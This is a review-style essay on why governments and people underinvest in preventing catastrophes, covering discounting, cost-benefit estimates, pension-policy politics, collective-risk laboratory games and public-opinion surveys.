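Someone who discounts the future at a constant rate sticks to their plans unless they learn something new. If they now think a programme will be worth starting in 2030, they will still think so when 2030 comes. Present bias is a different kind of impatience, in which people apply an extra discount to everything that is not immediate.

Suppose a prevention programme costs 100 in the year it starts and brings a benefit of 120 a year later. A government counts anything beyond the current year at 70 percent of its value. Starting now would cost 100 for a benefit it values at 84, so it declines. If the programme starts next year instead, the government values the cost at only 70 and the benefit still at 84, so it promises to start then. When next year comes, it again weighs a full cost of 100 against a benefit of 84 and makes the same promise, perhaps sincerely each time. A law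 that commits next year's budget might prevent these repeated delays, but a lower discount rate would not.

### The value of waiting for information

Delay can also be sensible. Suppose that preventing the $10 trillion loss costs $100 billion, and that nobody can get the money back if the danger is a false alarm. At a 3 percent discount rate, paying now removes a risk worth $206 billion, for an average gain of $106 billion. But suppose research will show within five years whether the danger is real, and prevention will still work then at the same price. If the world waits, it has only a 5 percent chance of having to pay, and the average gain rises to about $202 billion. The extra $96 billion is the option value of waiting, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

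Waiting stops being the better choice if the option to act later is likely enough to disappear. In the example, paying now is better if there is more than about a 47 percent chance that, after five years, research will have missed a real danger or the danger will have become unstoppable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the development of wild land as their case. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a wilderness once it is gone, so uncertainty is a reason to wait. With existential threats, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Money spent on a false alarm is gone, but a society can earn more, while it cannot recover from extinction.

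It can be better still to spend a little now to keep the option of acting later. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that waiting five years would be too late, and a $10 billion programme would cut that to 20 percent. On average, waiting without the programme gains $81 billion, paying the full $100 billion now gains $106 billion, and running the programme and then waiting gains $151 billion. Spare vaccine factories are this kind of spending, and so was the research that, on Hanson's reading, Russell wanted in 2019. The case for waiting therefore usually includes some early work, and it depends on someone actually doing the research.

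### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that governments can justify spending more on existential threats without appealing, as many advocates do, to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. They apply the US government's usual cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research.

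They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of one from these three sources at 17 percent or more over a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, that reduction would save an average of 181,500 American lives.

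US agencies value safety measures by what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the saved lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole cost falls at the start of the decade and the whole benefit at the end, and they discount at 7 percent. The benefit is still $646 billion, and Americans who are already alive would get about 80 percent of it. Under assumptions they consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

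The weakest estimate is how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that if there were a thousand worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one. They call that a low bar, and admit that they don't have room for a full defence. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is only about a thirtieth of the risk they start with. But if the true risk is ten times smaller, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

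The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), object to using such estimates at all. They accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but reply that governments have to prioritise and also give little attention to alien invasion. Shulman and Thornley can answer this objection well for pandemics, though not for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. This calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event.

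A second objection concerns the value of a life. Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, defends willingness to pay as the right basis for that value when the people whom a rule protects also bear its cost, because forcing them to buy protection they don't want hardly helps them. The package would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade. Wage studies show what workers accept for slightly riskier jobs, which is weak evidence of what they would pay for protection against an event that many of them think will never happen.

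Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, also think that many measures against catastrophe are likely to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they cite Shulman and Thornley for this, so they don't provide independent support. The argument looks strongest for pandemics and most speculative for AI. It also shows the limits of what one country will do. On the cautious assumptions, a $1 trillion package that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though several countries could share the cost and all gain.

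### When governments invest in the long term

If the $400 billion package is a bargain for Americans alive today, then discounting and free riding between countries cannot explain why their government hasn't funded it. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people struggle to imagine a catastrophe, and that campaigners bear much of the burden of working for a safer world but get little of the benefit. Politicians also have little reason to take up the cause. Nordhaus argued in 1975 that if voters judge governments on past performance, even a perfect democracy will make decisions "biased against future generations".

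Yet governments do sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compares a century of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to explain when this happens. Boston's *Governing for the Future* (2014) summarises the conditions Jacobs found. Politicians need some electoral safety, so that voters won't remove them for the short-term cost. Political elites need to agree that the policy will bring long-term returns and is unlikely to fail. The country also needs the institutional capacity to make the investment, which depends largely on whether organised groups such as employers and unions find it acceptable.

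Electoral safety alone is not enough to make governments accept early costs for later benefits. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher had a huge majority and a divided opposition, but, as Jacobs (2008) points out in *The Politics of When*, that year's British pension reform mostly scheduled benefit cuts for future pensioners and required little money up front. In the United States, Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan were first-term presidents with low to modest poll ratings. But Carter's 1977 pension reform was the largest peacetime tax increase in US history up to then, initially costing more than 0.4 percent of national income a year, and Reagan's 1983 reform also raised taxes quickly to build up reserves for later decades.

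Jacobs explains the difference by whether organised groups could shift future costs onto others. An employers' federation looks further ahead than most voters and may accept a tax now to avoid a larger one later. But it would rather push the future cost onto pensioners, which costs it nothing today. In Britain, groups allied with the governing party could do that. In the United States, power was divided between the president and two loosely disciplined chambers of Congress, so the likely losers could block such a shift, and paying early became the best option left. Jacobs's theory predicts that divided power can help with long-term investment, but only if politicians also have protection from voters. Political scientists usually expect divided power to make painful reforms harder.

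A later study of climate policy in high-income democracies, *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, found that electoral safety, which proportional voting increases, plays a similar role. It also found that regular bargaining between industry and the state helps, because governments can use it to compensate those who lose from climate policy.

Pensions are an easier case than existential threats because most future pensioners have already been born and can be counted, and a country that invests in its pension system keeps the benefit. Even so, officials wrongly expected the 1983 reform to keep the US system solvent until 2060. By the 2020s they expected its reserves to run out in the 2030s. It is much harder to agree on the long-term returns from preventing a danger that has never occurred. On the other hand, no group can shift extinction onto another,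 which by Jacobs's reasoning should make organised groups more willing to pay for prevention. But they can still try to shift the cost to rivals at home and, when the danger is global, to other countries.

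## Laboratory experiments: groups that must pay now to avoid a shared loss

Game theorists attribute weak prevention to free riding, and economists attribute part of it to impatience. The two are hard to separate in real negotiations, because nobody can rerun a climate treaty with one of them removed. Researchers can approximate this in a laboratory by paying volunteers to play a game and changing one rule at a time. Most of their experiments on distant dangers use some version of the collective-risk dilemma, in which group members must jointly contribute a target sum or risk losing the money they kept.

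### The basic game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4into a "climate account", and everyone sees who paid what, under false names. By the end the account must hold €120, or €20 per player. If it does, the players take home whatever they have kept. If it doesn't, a random draw decides whether they lose it all. Nobody gets back what they paid in. That money goes towards a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate.

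Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. When missing the target meant a 90 percent chance of losing everything, five of the ten groups reached it. One group reached it when the chance was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

In the last two results, the players had no clear financial reason to reach the target, so missing it was not really a failure to cooperate. At a risk of 10 percent, players in a group that pays nothing keep €36 each on average, while players in a group that just meets the target keep €20. At 50 percent, both groups average €20. Only at 90 percent, where paying nothing leaves an average of €4, were the players clearly better off reaching the target, and half the groups still missed it. Most of those came close, which is the worst way to fail, because the players had paid almost as much as the successful groups and then probably lost the rest. A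 player who expects the others to make up a shortfall can gain by paying less, and only a few such players are enough to make a group miss the target.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Milinski's players always knew the target, but some players in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) and later experiments did not. Ten students each receive €11, which they can spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip pays €0.05 to each member, whoever bought it, so it is worth €0.50 to the group. The group therefore gains from every €0.10 chip, but the €1 chips are worth buying only to avert a catastrophe, in which every member loses €15. Each student also has €20 that they can't spend on chips, so nobody ends up in debt. Before anyone buys chips, each player proposes a total for the group and pledges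 an amount of their own, but neither is binding.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, compared ten groups facing a certain threshold for catastrophe with ten facing an uncertain one. When the threshold was 150 chips, players proposed a group total of 152 on average and bought 151, and eight groups avoided the catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the best joint plan was to buy all 200. Players proposed 166 on average and pledged a combined total of about 160, but bought only 77. Nine of these groups had no chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance.

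In a version with no catastrophe, groups bought 49 chips on average. Players therefore bought more when they faced a catastrophe with an unknown threshold, but not enough to prevent it. The 2012 experiment also tested uncertainty about the size of the loss, which did not undermine cooperation.

With these payoffs, the critical width beyond which cooperation should break down is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction with three more ranges, all centred on 150:

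| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance | 18% |

An uncertainty of only 7 percent on either side of the midpoint was enough to make every group fail. That percentage doesn't apply to real dangers, because the critical width grows with the size of the loss, but the change was strikingly abrupt.

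The last column is relevant to climate summits, where governments make pledges that nobody can enforce. Players who faced little uncertainty told the researchers afterwards that they had pledged to signal what they would do, while those who faced a lot had mostly pledged to get others to contribute. Pledges made for that second reason don't show what a player will pay, and the other players seem to have known this. Barrett and Dannenberg think their results explain why countries agree on a goal for avoiding catastrophe and then act as if they were blind to the risk. The resemblance is close, although governments also break pledges for reasons that students in a laboratory don't have, such as losing an election.

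### When the reward comes later

In all these games, the players collected their winnings soon after paying. In 2013 Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues added a delay. Six players again had €40 each and ten rounds in which to collect €120, but this time they kept whatever they hadn't paid in, even if the group failed. If the group missed the target, it had a 90 percent chance of losing a further €45 per player. Some groups would receive this money the next day and others after seven weeks. For a third set of groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide for decades and provide valuable timber for later generations.

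Seven of ten groups reached the target when the reward came the next day, and four of ten did when it came after seven weeks, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013). None of the 11 groups in the tree condition reached it. The average total was €108 for the next-day groups, €83 for the seven-week groups and €57 for the tree groups. One tree group reached €116, according to Jacquet in Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

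With so few groups, the difference between seven and four could easily be chance. The result for the trees is much less likely to be chance, but the tree condition changed more than the date of the reward. With next-day payment, a player who pays a fair share in a successful group leaves with €65, the €20 they kept plus the €45 reward. In the tree condition the same player leaves with €20, and would have had €40 by paying nothing. Someone who cared only about money would therefore pay nothing for the trees. The total of €57 was far more than that, but still far less than the amount needed for the trees.

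Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, repeated the experiment at the University of Western Australia. Nine of ten groups succeeded with next-day payment, and two of ten succeeded in the tree condition. Across both experiments, 16 of 20 next-day groups and 2 of 21 tree groups succeeded, so the effect is solid even if chance made Jacquet's count of zero successful tree groups a little low.

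In the Australian experiment, players in the tree condition began much like the others. Fair payments of $2 were more common than selfish payments of nothing until about the third round. People who cared nothing for later generations would have paid nothing from the start, so some of these players appear to have been willing to pay at first and to have given up as they saw what the rest were paying.

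Delay can produce this kind of discouragement even when the reward goes to the players themselves. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, used a simple public goods game without a threshold. Postponing the benefits by a year, but not the costs, cut contributions by about half. Impatient players responded most. Players also expected less from the rest of the group and became less willing to match any given level of contributions from others. Kölle and Lauer had to raise the return on each contribution by 92 percent to restore contributions to their original level. That corresponds to a discount rate of about 50 percent a year, compared with the roughly 30 percent typically found when people choose only for themselves.

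Postponing the cost instead of the benefit raised contributions by about 70 percent. Postponing both by a year made no difference. Governments can similarly postpone the cost of prevention by borrowing, though the people who benefit will then also have to repay the debt.

### Selfishness towards the future, or distrust of contemporaries?

The players in the oak-tree experiment may therefore have cared too little about later generations, or they may have cared but not trusted each other to pay. These explanations are hard to separate when people always decide in groups. *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) separated them by letting some people decide alone.

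Bayle and colleagues recruited visitors to a science festival in Montpellier for a game with five "generations", each made up of different visitors. The first generation had a stock of 60 units and could take some or all of it for money. If a generation took 30 or fewer, the stock grew back for the next one. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. In one version, a single person decided for the whole generation. In the other, three people each took up to 20 units at the same time, without talking. People deciding alone earned €0.15 per unit and people in threes earned €0.45, so taking half the stock instead of all of it cost each person €4.50 in both versions.

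When asked what they would do as the first generation, 97.8 percent of people who decided alone conserved the stock. Among people deciding in groups of three, 69.9 percent took no more than their fair share of ten units. Later generations were equally powerless in both versions, so indifference to them can't explain the difference.

Small differences in behaviour have large consequences here, because one greedy player can cause the stock to be lost. Bayle and colleagues estimate that the stock would last for 4.7 generations out of five when people decide alone and for 1.7 when they decide in threes. The estimate for threes is too pessimistic because it counts a generation as lost whenever any one player takes more than ten units, whereas the rule of the game limits only the total. Three people who take 5, 10 and 15 units still save the stock. Many players took much less than their share,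 and the stock lasted longer when Bayle and colleagues simulated generations from the amounts people actually chose.

Their explanation combines altruism with belief. Suppose that a player can take at most *z* units without pushing the generation over the limit. Restraint then costs 20 − *z* units, and in one version of the model the player holds back only if

β × *p* ≥ (20 − *z*) ÷ (50 − *z*)

where β is how much the player cares about later generations and *p* is how likely they think it is that the others will hold back enough. If the others take ten each, *z* is 10 and the right-hand side is 0.25. A player with a β of 0.4 who is certain of the others has a product of 0.4, and conserves. If the same player thinks the chance is only even, the product falls to 0.2, and they take all 20 units. They care about the future exactly as much as before, but have a lower opinion of the other two.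 Someone who decides alone doesn't need to form an opinion of anybody.

Bayle and colleagues admit that another explanation fits the data. Some people may care little about the future and use the others as an excuse, telling themselves that the stock will survive anyway. People who decide alone don't have this excuse. If so, part of the gap between 2 and 30 percent comes from selfishness that people act on only in groups. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right because they didn't ask the players what they expected of each other.

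In a similar experiment, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023, *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*) asked online players to predict how much the other four members of their group would take. These predictions explained much of what the players took themselves, as the distrust explanation requires. But people who have already decided to be greedy may find it comfortable to predict greed in others, and Balmford and colleagues did not pay players for accurate predictions.

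The "future generations" in Montpellier were other visitors to the same festival, some perhaps standing in the same queue. It's much easier to care about them than about people who might sit under an oak in eighty years. The visitors were also probably more concerned about the environment than most people, and they earned an average of €2.58 for ten minutes. So Bayle's result doesn't overturn Jacquet's. It shows that people who would willingly make a sacrifice for their successors may refuse when the outcome also depends on their contemporaries, and that this can do more damage than indifference to the future. Neither experiment had anyone decide alone about the trees, so it's unknown whether this would still do more damage than indifference if the successors were strangers not yet born.

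Bayle's game may understate the problem in one respect. Each of the three players had their own 20 units, which the others could not take. But fishing fleets and oil companies compete for the same stock, so whatever one leaves behind, another may take.

### Binding votes

If distrust is a large part of the problem, a rule that binds everyone should help more than appeals to care about the future. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested such a rule in an earlier version of the same game. Five players share a pool of 100 units. Each can take up to 20, and the pool refills for the next group, or generation, only if they take 50 or fewer in total. When everyone chose freely, 68 percent of players took a fair share of ten or fewer, but only 4 of 18 pools survived the first generation and none was left for the fourth.

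Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting gives selfish players no reason to propose less, and a selfish majority could still empty the pool, so it works only because most people don't want to do that. It stops a minority from emptying the pool against the majority's wishes. It also removes the fear of being the only one to make a sacrifice, and the share of players who chose a fair amount rose from 68 to 88 percent.

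Balmford and colleagues worked out how much each of these effects contributes by taking the choices of people who had played without a vote and recalculating the results as if the median had applied to everyone. With a known threshold, applying the median this way raised the share of pools that refilled in their simulations from 19 to 33 percent. Among people who knew they were voting, the share was 90 percent, so most of the improvement came from players behaving differently.

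They also tried a threshold that could lie anywhere from 30 to 50 units, the kind of uncertainty that made Barrett and Dannenberg's groups fail. With voting, 85 percent of pools refilled, compared with 88 percent when players knew the threshold. That is encouraging, because a vote would be much easier to arrange than an exact forecast of a tipping point. But the result doesn't fully test whether voting can overcome the harm from uncertainty, because uncertainty did no measurable harm in this game even without voting (23 percent of pools refilled, against 17 percent with a known threshold). This is probably because cooperation without voting was already so poor that it had little room to fall.

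The vote has to bind everyone. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players ignore it, most of the improvement disappeared. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of pools lasted for 15 generations, compared with 84 percent under a vote that bound all five. The researchers compare the partly binding vote to the Kyoto Protocol, whose obligations did not bind every large emitter. The comparison is fair, but the researchers imposed the binding vote, so the experiment did not test whether players would agree to one. Countries have to agree to be bound, and the governments that most want to free ride have the least reason to agree.

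Hauser and colleagues point out that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for differences in wealth, education and corruption. Even if that is true, it may not help much with a global danger, because an election in one country doesn't bind another. Countries also negotiate through representatives, and Balmford and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Milinski and others as evidence that cooperation can fall when voters elect representatives to decide for them.

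### Persuasion

Persuasion does not require players to agree to binding rules. Hurlstone and colleagues gave a further ten groups in the tree condition short passages before the first, fourth and seventh rounds. In one, they reminded players that they would die and that their actions would outlive them. In another, they described how helpless future generations are. In the third, they recalled the soldiers of the Second World War and asked players to pass on the favour. Seven of these ten groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten that read no passages.

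Payments were highest after the passage about the war, at $39, compared with $34 for helplessness and $32 for death. Groups without messages paid about $26 over a similar number of rounds. (Hurlstone and colleagues give $23, but that covers three rounds, whereas the last message in each group could affect four.) The differences between the messages are too small to rank them confidently. The messages mainly kept more players at the fair share of $2. They didn't lead many more players to pay $4 to cover for others, and selfish payments still gradually became more common as the game went on.

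This is a large effect for about 750 words of reading, and it suggests that much of the apparent indifference in the tree condition was inattention. The setting may also have contributed. Players had read that failing to act on climate change would be disastrous for their grandchildren, and volunteers in a university laboratory can guess what the researcher hopes to see. Voters see such appeals along with others urging them to keep their money.

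Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, recruited 1,283 people online to play five rounds of a game about a flood. In every round, each member of a group of five got ten tokens, and the group had to give an average of six per player or face an 80 percent chance of losing the tokens they had kept. After making a first choice, some players chatted with an AI assistant for at least half a minute and could then revise that choice. The researchers had instructed some assistants to encourage giving and others to encourage selfishness.

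Groups without any message met the target in an average of 3.75 out of five rounds, and a fixed written message made no difference. Cooperative assistants raised the average to between 4.2 and 4.3, mostly through a first-round effect that then faded. Selfish assistants lowered it to 2.5, or to 2.0 when they adapted their arguments to the player's personality, and their effect lasted throughout the game. Players they persuaded to keep more tokens earned about $0.50 in bonuses instead of $0.68, because their groups flooded more often.

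Møller and colleagues worry that selfishness may be easier to spread than cooperation. The experiment gives some support for this, but the selfish assistants suggested larger changes, typically giving two or three tokens fewer, while cooperative ones suggested giving one more. Groups left to themselves also gave 6.3 tokens per player, just above the six they needed, so a small decrease made them miss the target in many more rounds, while an increase could help them reach it in only a few more.

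Players can also encourage each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even when they came from different cultures. The messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep paying after the group had fallen behind. Negotiators may therefore gain more from keeping willing countries committed than from trying to persuade unwilling ones.

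### From volunteers to states

The success rates in these experiments are almost useless for predicting whether a real treaty would succeed, because they depend on payoffs the researchers chose. Comparisons between two versions of the same game are more useful. If a wider range of possible thresholds makes students break their promises, it may also make governments more likely to break theirs, though nobody knows by how much.

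The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the stakes are small. Balmford and colleagues, whose players could win at most $1 beyond their fee, cite evidence that the size of the stakes has little effect on how people play. But one of the studies they cite tested stakes of $1, which is no guide to a choice that could cost a country several percent of its income, let alone threaten its existence. The players were also spending money that a researcher had just given them, and people may give up such money more easily than they pay taxes.

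Anonymity probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. Jacquet thinks her groups would have done better if players could reward, punish or shame each other. Governments know which of their neighbours has broken a promise, and can bring it up at the next trade negotiation. On the other hand, most experiments give every player the same wealth and the same amount to lose. Students in a group of six who each start with €40 can work out a fair share in a few seconds, but countries differ enormously in wealth and in what they could lose, and can argue for years about what is fair.

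The effect of having so few rounds is harder to judge. In Hurlstone's tree condition, selfishness grew over ten rounds, which suggests that longer games would go worse. Møller and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Szekely and others (2021) that suggests the opposite. In that experiment, players developed shared expectations about how much one ought to give, and once these were established, behaviour depended less on the current level of risk. Climate diplomacy has lasted for more than thirty years, which is long enough for either process to occur.

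The volunteers also decided for themselves, whereas a minister decides for people who may object. This difference especially matters for Bayle's finding. A government deciding whether to cut its emissions is like a player in a group of nearly two hundred, while one deciding on its own flood walls is like the person who decides alone. Governments have neglected flood walls too, so some of the obstacles must lie inside countries, where voters, parties and ministries also have to rely on each other.

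## Surveys: what the public thinks of distant dangers and of paying to prevent them

Surveys don't clearly show whether a government that spends little on preventing catastrophes is doing what its voters want, as many political scientists have assumed. One reason is that people give different answers to questions that seem similar.

### Large numbers of deaths

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a good or a loss with little regard to its size. When the loss is human lives, the psychologist Paul Slovic calls it psychic numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) argues that caring people ignore genocide because feelings move people to help more than calculation does, and feelings evolved to deal with visible dangers to oneself and a few others. As the number of victims grows, each further death adds less feeling than the one before.

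*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) describes an earlier study in which the perceived size of a war grew with the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32. A war with nine times as many deaths therefore seemed about twice as large. (The paper says three times, but its exponent gives two.) If the same rule held for much larger numbers, a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people would feel only about nine times as bad as one that killed 8 million. But when the researchers gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

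In their first experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine running a small country that could send clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. The water would save 4,500 lives in either of two camps, one with 11,000 people and one with 250,000. The students compared each water programme with spending on roads or jobs, on a scale from −6 to +6. Their ratings averaged 0.45 for helping the small camp and −0.20 for helping the large one. In a second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive, and the ratings were again higher when the camp was small.

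Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured the effect of camp size by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1. The second experiment replicated twice, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24 compared with 0.55 in the original. The first gave the opposite result in all three attempts. The original effect was 0.14 in favour of the small camp, and the new ones were 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in favour of the large camp. People seem to value the same number of lives differently depending on how many others are at risk, but whether they value them more in a small group or a large one depends on how researchers ask.

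A stronger claim is that sympathy starts to fall with the second victim. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues asked 208 Swedish students how much they would give to help one or two hungry children. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When 168 other students gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

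In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine being a British minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of several flood projects. Participants allotted about £13,000 to save one British life, but only £7 per person to save a group of more than 10,000. The £7 figure is misleading because the cap allowed no more than about £9 per person. For smaller groups, where few participants reached the cap, total spending rose from about £13,000 for one life to £23,000 for 32, so people wanted to spend more to save more lives, but far less than proportionally. Such numbing to larger numbers would lead voters to undervalue preventing an existential threat compared with preventing a smaller disaster, but not to ignore it.

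### How bad people think extinction would be

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because only extinction rules out any future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States a version of this question in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80 percent. The table covers respondents who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, from no catastrophe as best to extinction as worst. It gives the share who saw the bigger difference between 80 and 100 percent, and so judged extinction uniquely bad.

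| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a far better world | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims, and that many don't think about the lost future until someone mentions it. The results fit this well, except that the difference between the American figure for sterility and the unprompted one could be due to chance. The reminder was a strong hint, since it told participants to consider the long term and explained that extinction would leave no long-term future. Even after reading it, about half the British participants and most of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

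Schubert and colleagues suggest this could partly explain why societies spend so little on existential threats. But someone who thinks the death of 80 percent of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction has ample reason to pay to prevent both. Shulman and Thornley's case for their $400 billion package didn't depend on future generations at all. The public also says it wants prevention. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and participants leaned on average towards thinking that funding its prevention mattered more than funding areas such as education and health care.

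That enthusiasm fades when people have to rank extinction among other problems. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When they asked 251 others to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But people disagreed sharply. The ranks they gave extinction varied more than random answers would have, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

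Disbelief doesn't fully explain the low ranking. The median participant in the group of 185 put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, which is high enough to justify a lot of spending, but said the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to become the top priority. Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's minds in two experiments. In one, they first asked participants how likely a disaster that killed a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but participants ranked extinction no higher against other issues. In the other, they spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size. The lesson didn't raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction either, and those who took it thought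 extinction less likely than those who did not.

Coleman and colleagues' averages give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Participants who had received neither treatment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards current problems in the second, although the questions were nearly the same and the experiments were only two months apart. People who have seldom thought about extinction may not have a settled view on it.

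### Paying to prepare for disasters

Floods, storms and epidemics are a fairer test of what people would pay for, because people know roughly what they are like. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief afterwards. The median allocation to preparedness was 48 percent.

People who had lived through a disaster did not give more than others, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured that experience by participants' own accounts or by local records of injuries and damage. People who expected more disasters in their county didn't give more either. The most patient participants gave more than the least patient, but only by about two percentage points. Together, all the factors the researchers measured, including income and party, accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation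 in the answers.

Information had a somewhat larger effect. Some participants read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million, or 12 percent, more than the $44 million average among people who had not read this, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings. Average support for a dam that would save about $20 million in flood damage was 68 out of 100 when the dam cost $2 million and only slightly lower, at 63, when it cost $14 million.

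Voters may also doubt that the government will deliver what it promises. Bechtel and Mannino report that the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that support for long-term reforms depends on the trustworthiness of the officials who would carry them out. Even a perfectly patient voter could therefore reject a flood programme, and a politician who wanted that vote would need to make the promise more believable. The disaster survey offers this explanation little support, since trust in politics made no measurable difference to how people divided the $100 million. But someone who trusts the government may expect it to do both jobs well, in which case trust would not affect how they divide the money.

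In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short argue that their colleagues have misjudged voters. In 2021 they asked 2,932 Americans whether the government should put disaster prevention, which they define to include preparedness, ahead of relief. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. People with little trust in government were less supportive of prevention, but a clear majority of them still put it first, as did a majority of Trump voters. Before the researchers distinguished prevention from relief, 30 percent of participants mentioned prevention in their own words and 33 percent mentioned relief. The pandemic could have inflated support for prevention in 2021, but a second survey of 2,104 people in 2023 gave similar results.

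Gilens and colleagues also described imaginary governors running for re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. Prevention spending raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief. Every participant knew exactly what the governor had done, which is rarely true of real voters.

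The 69 percent for prevention is hard to reconcile with the median of 48 percent for preparedness. Wording may explain part of the difference, since stopping a disaster sounds better than getting ready for one. Gilens and colleagues see no conflict, and take the 48 percent as a sign of strong support because it is far larger than the share the US government spends on preparedness.

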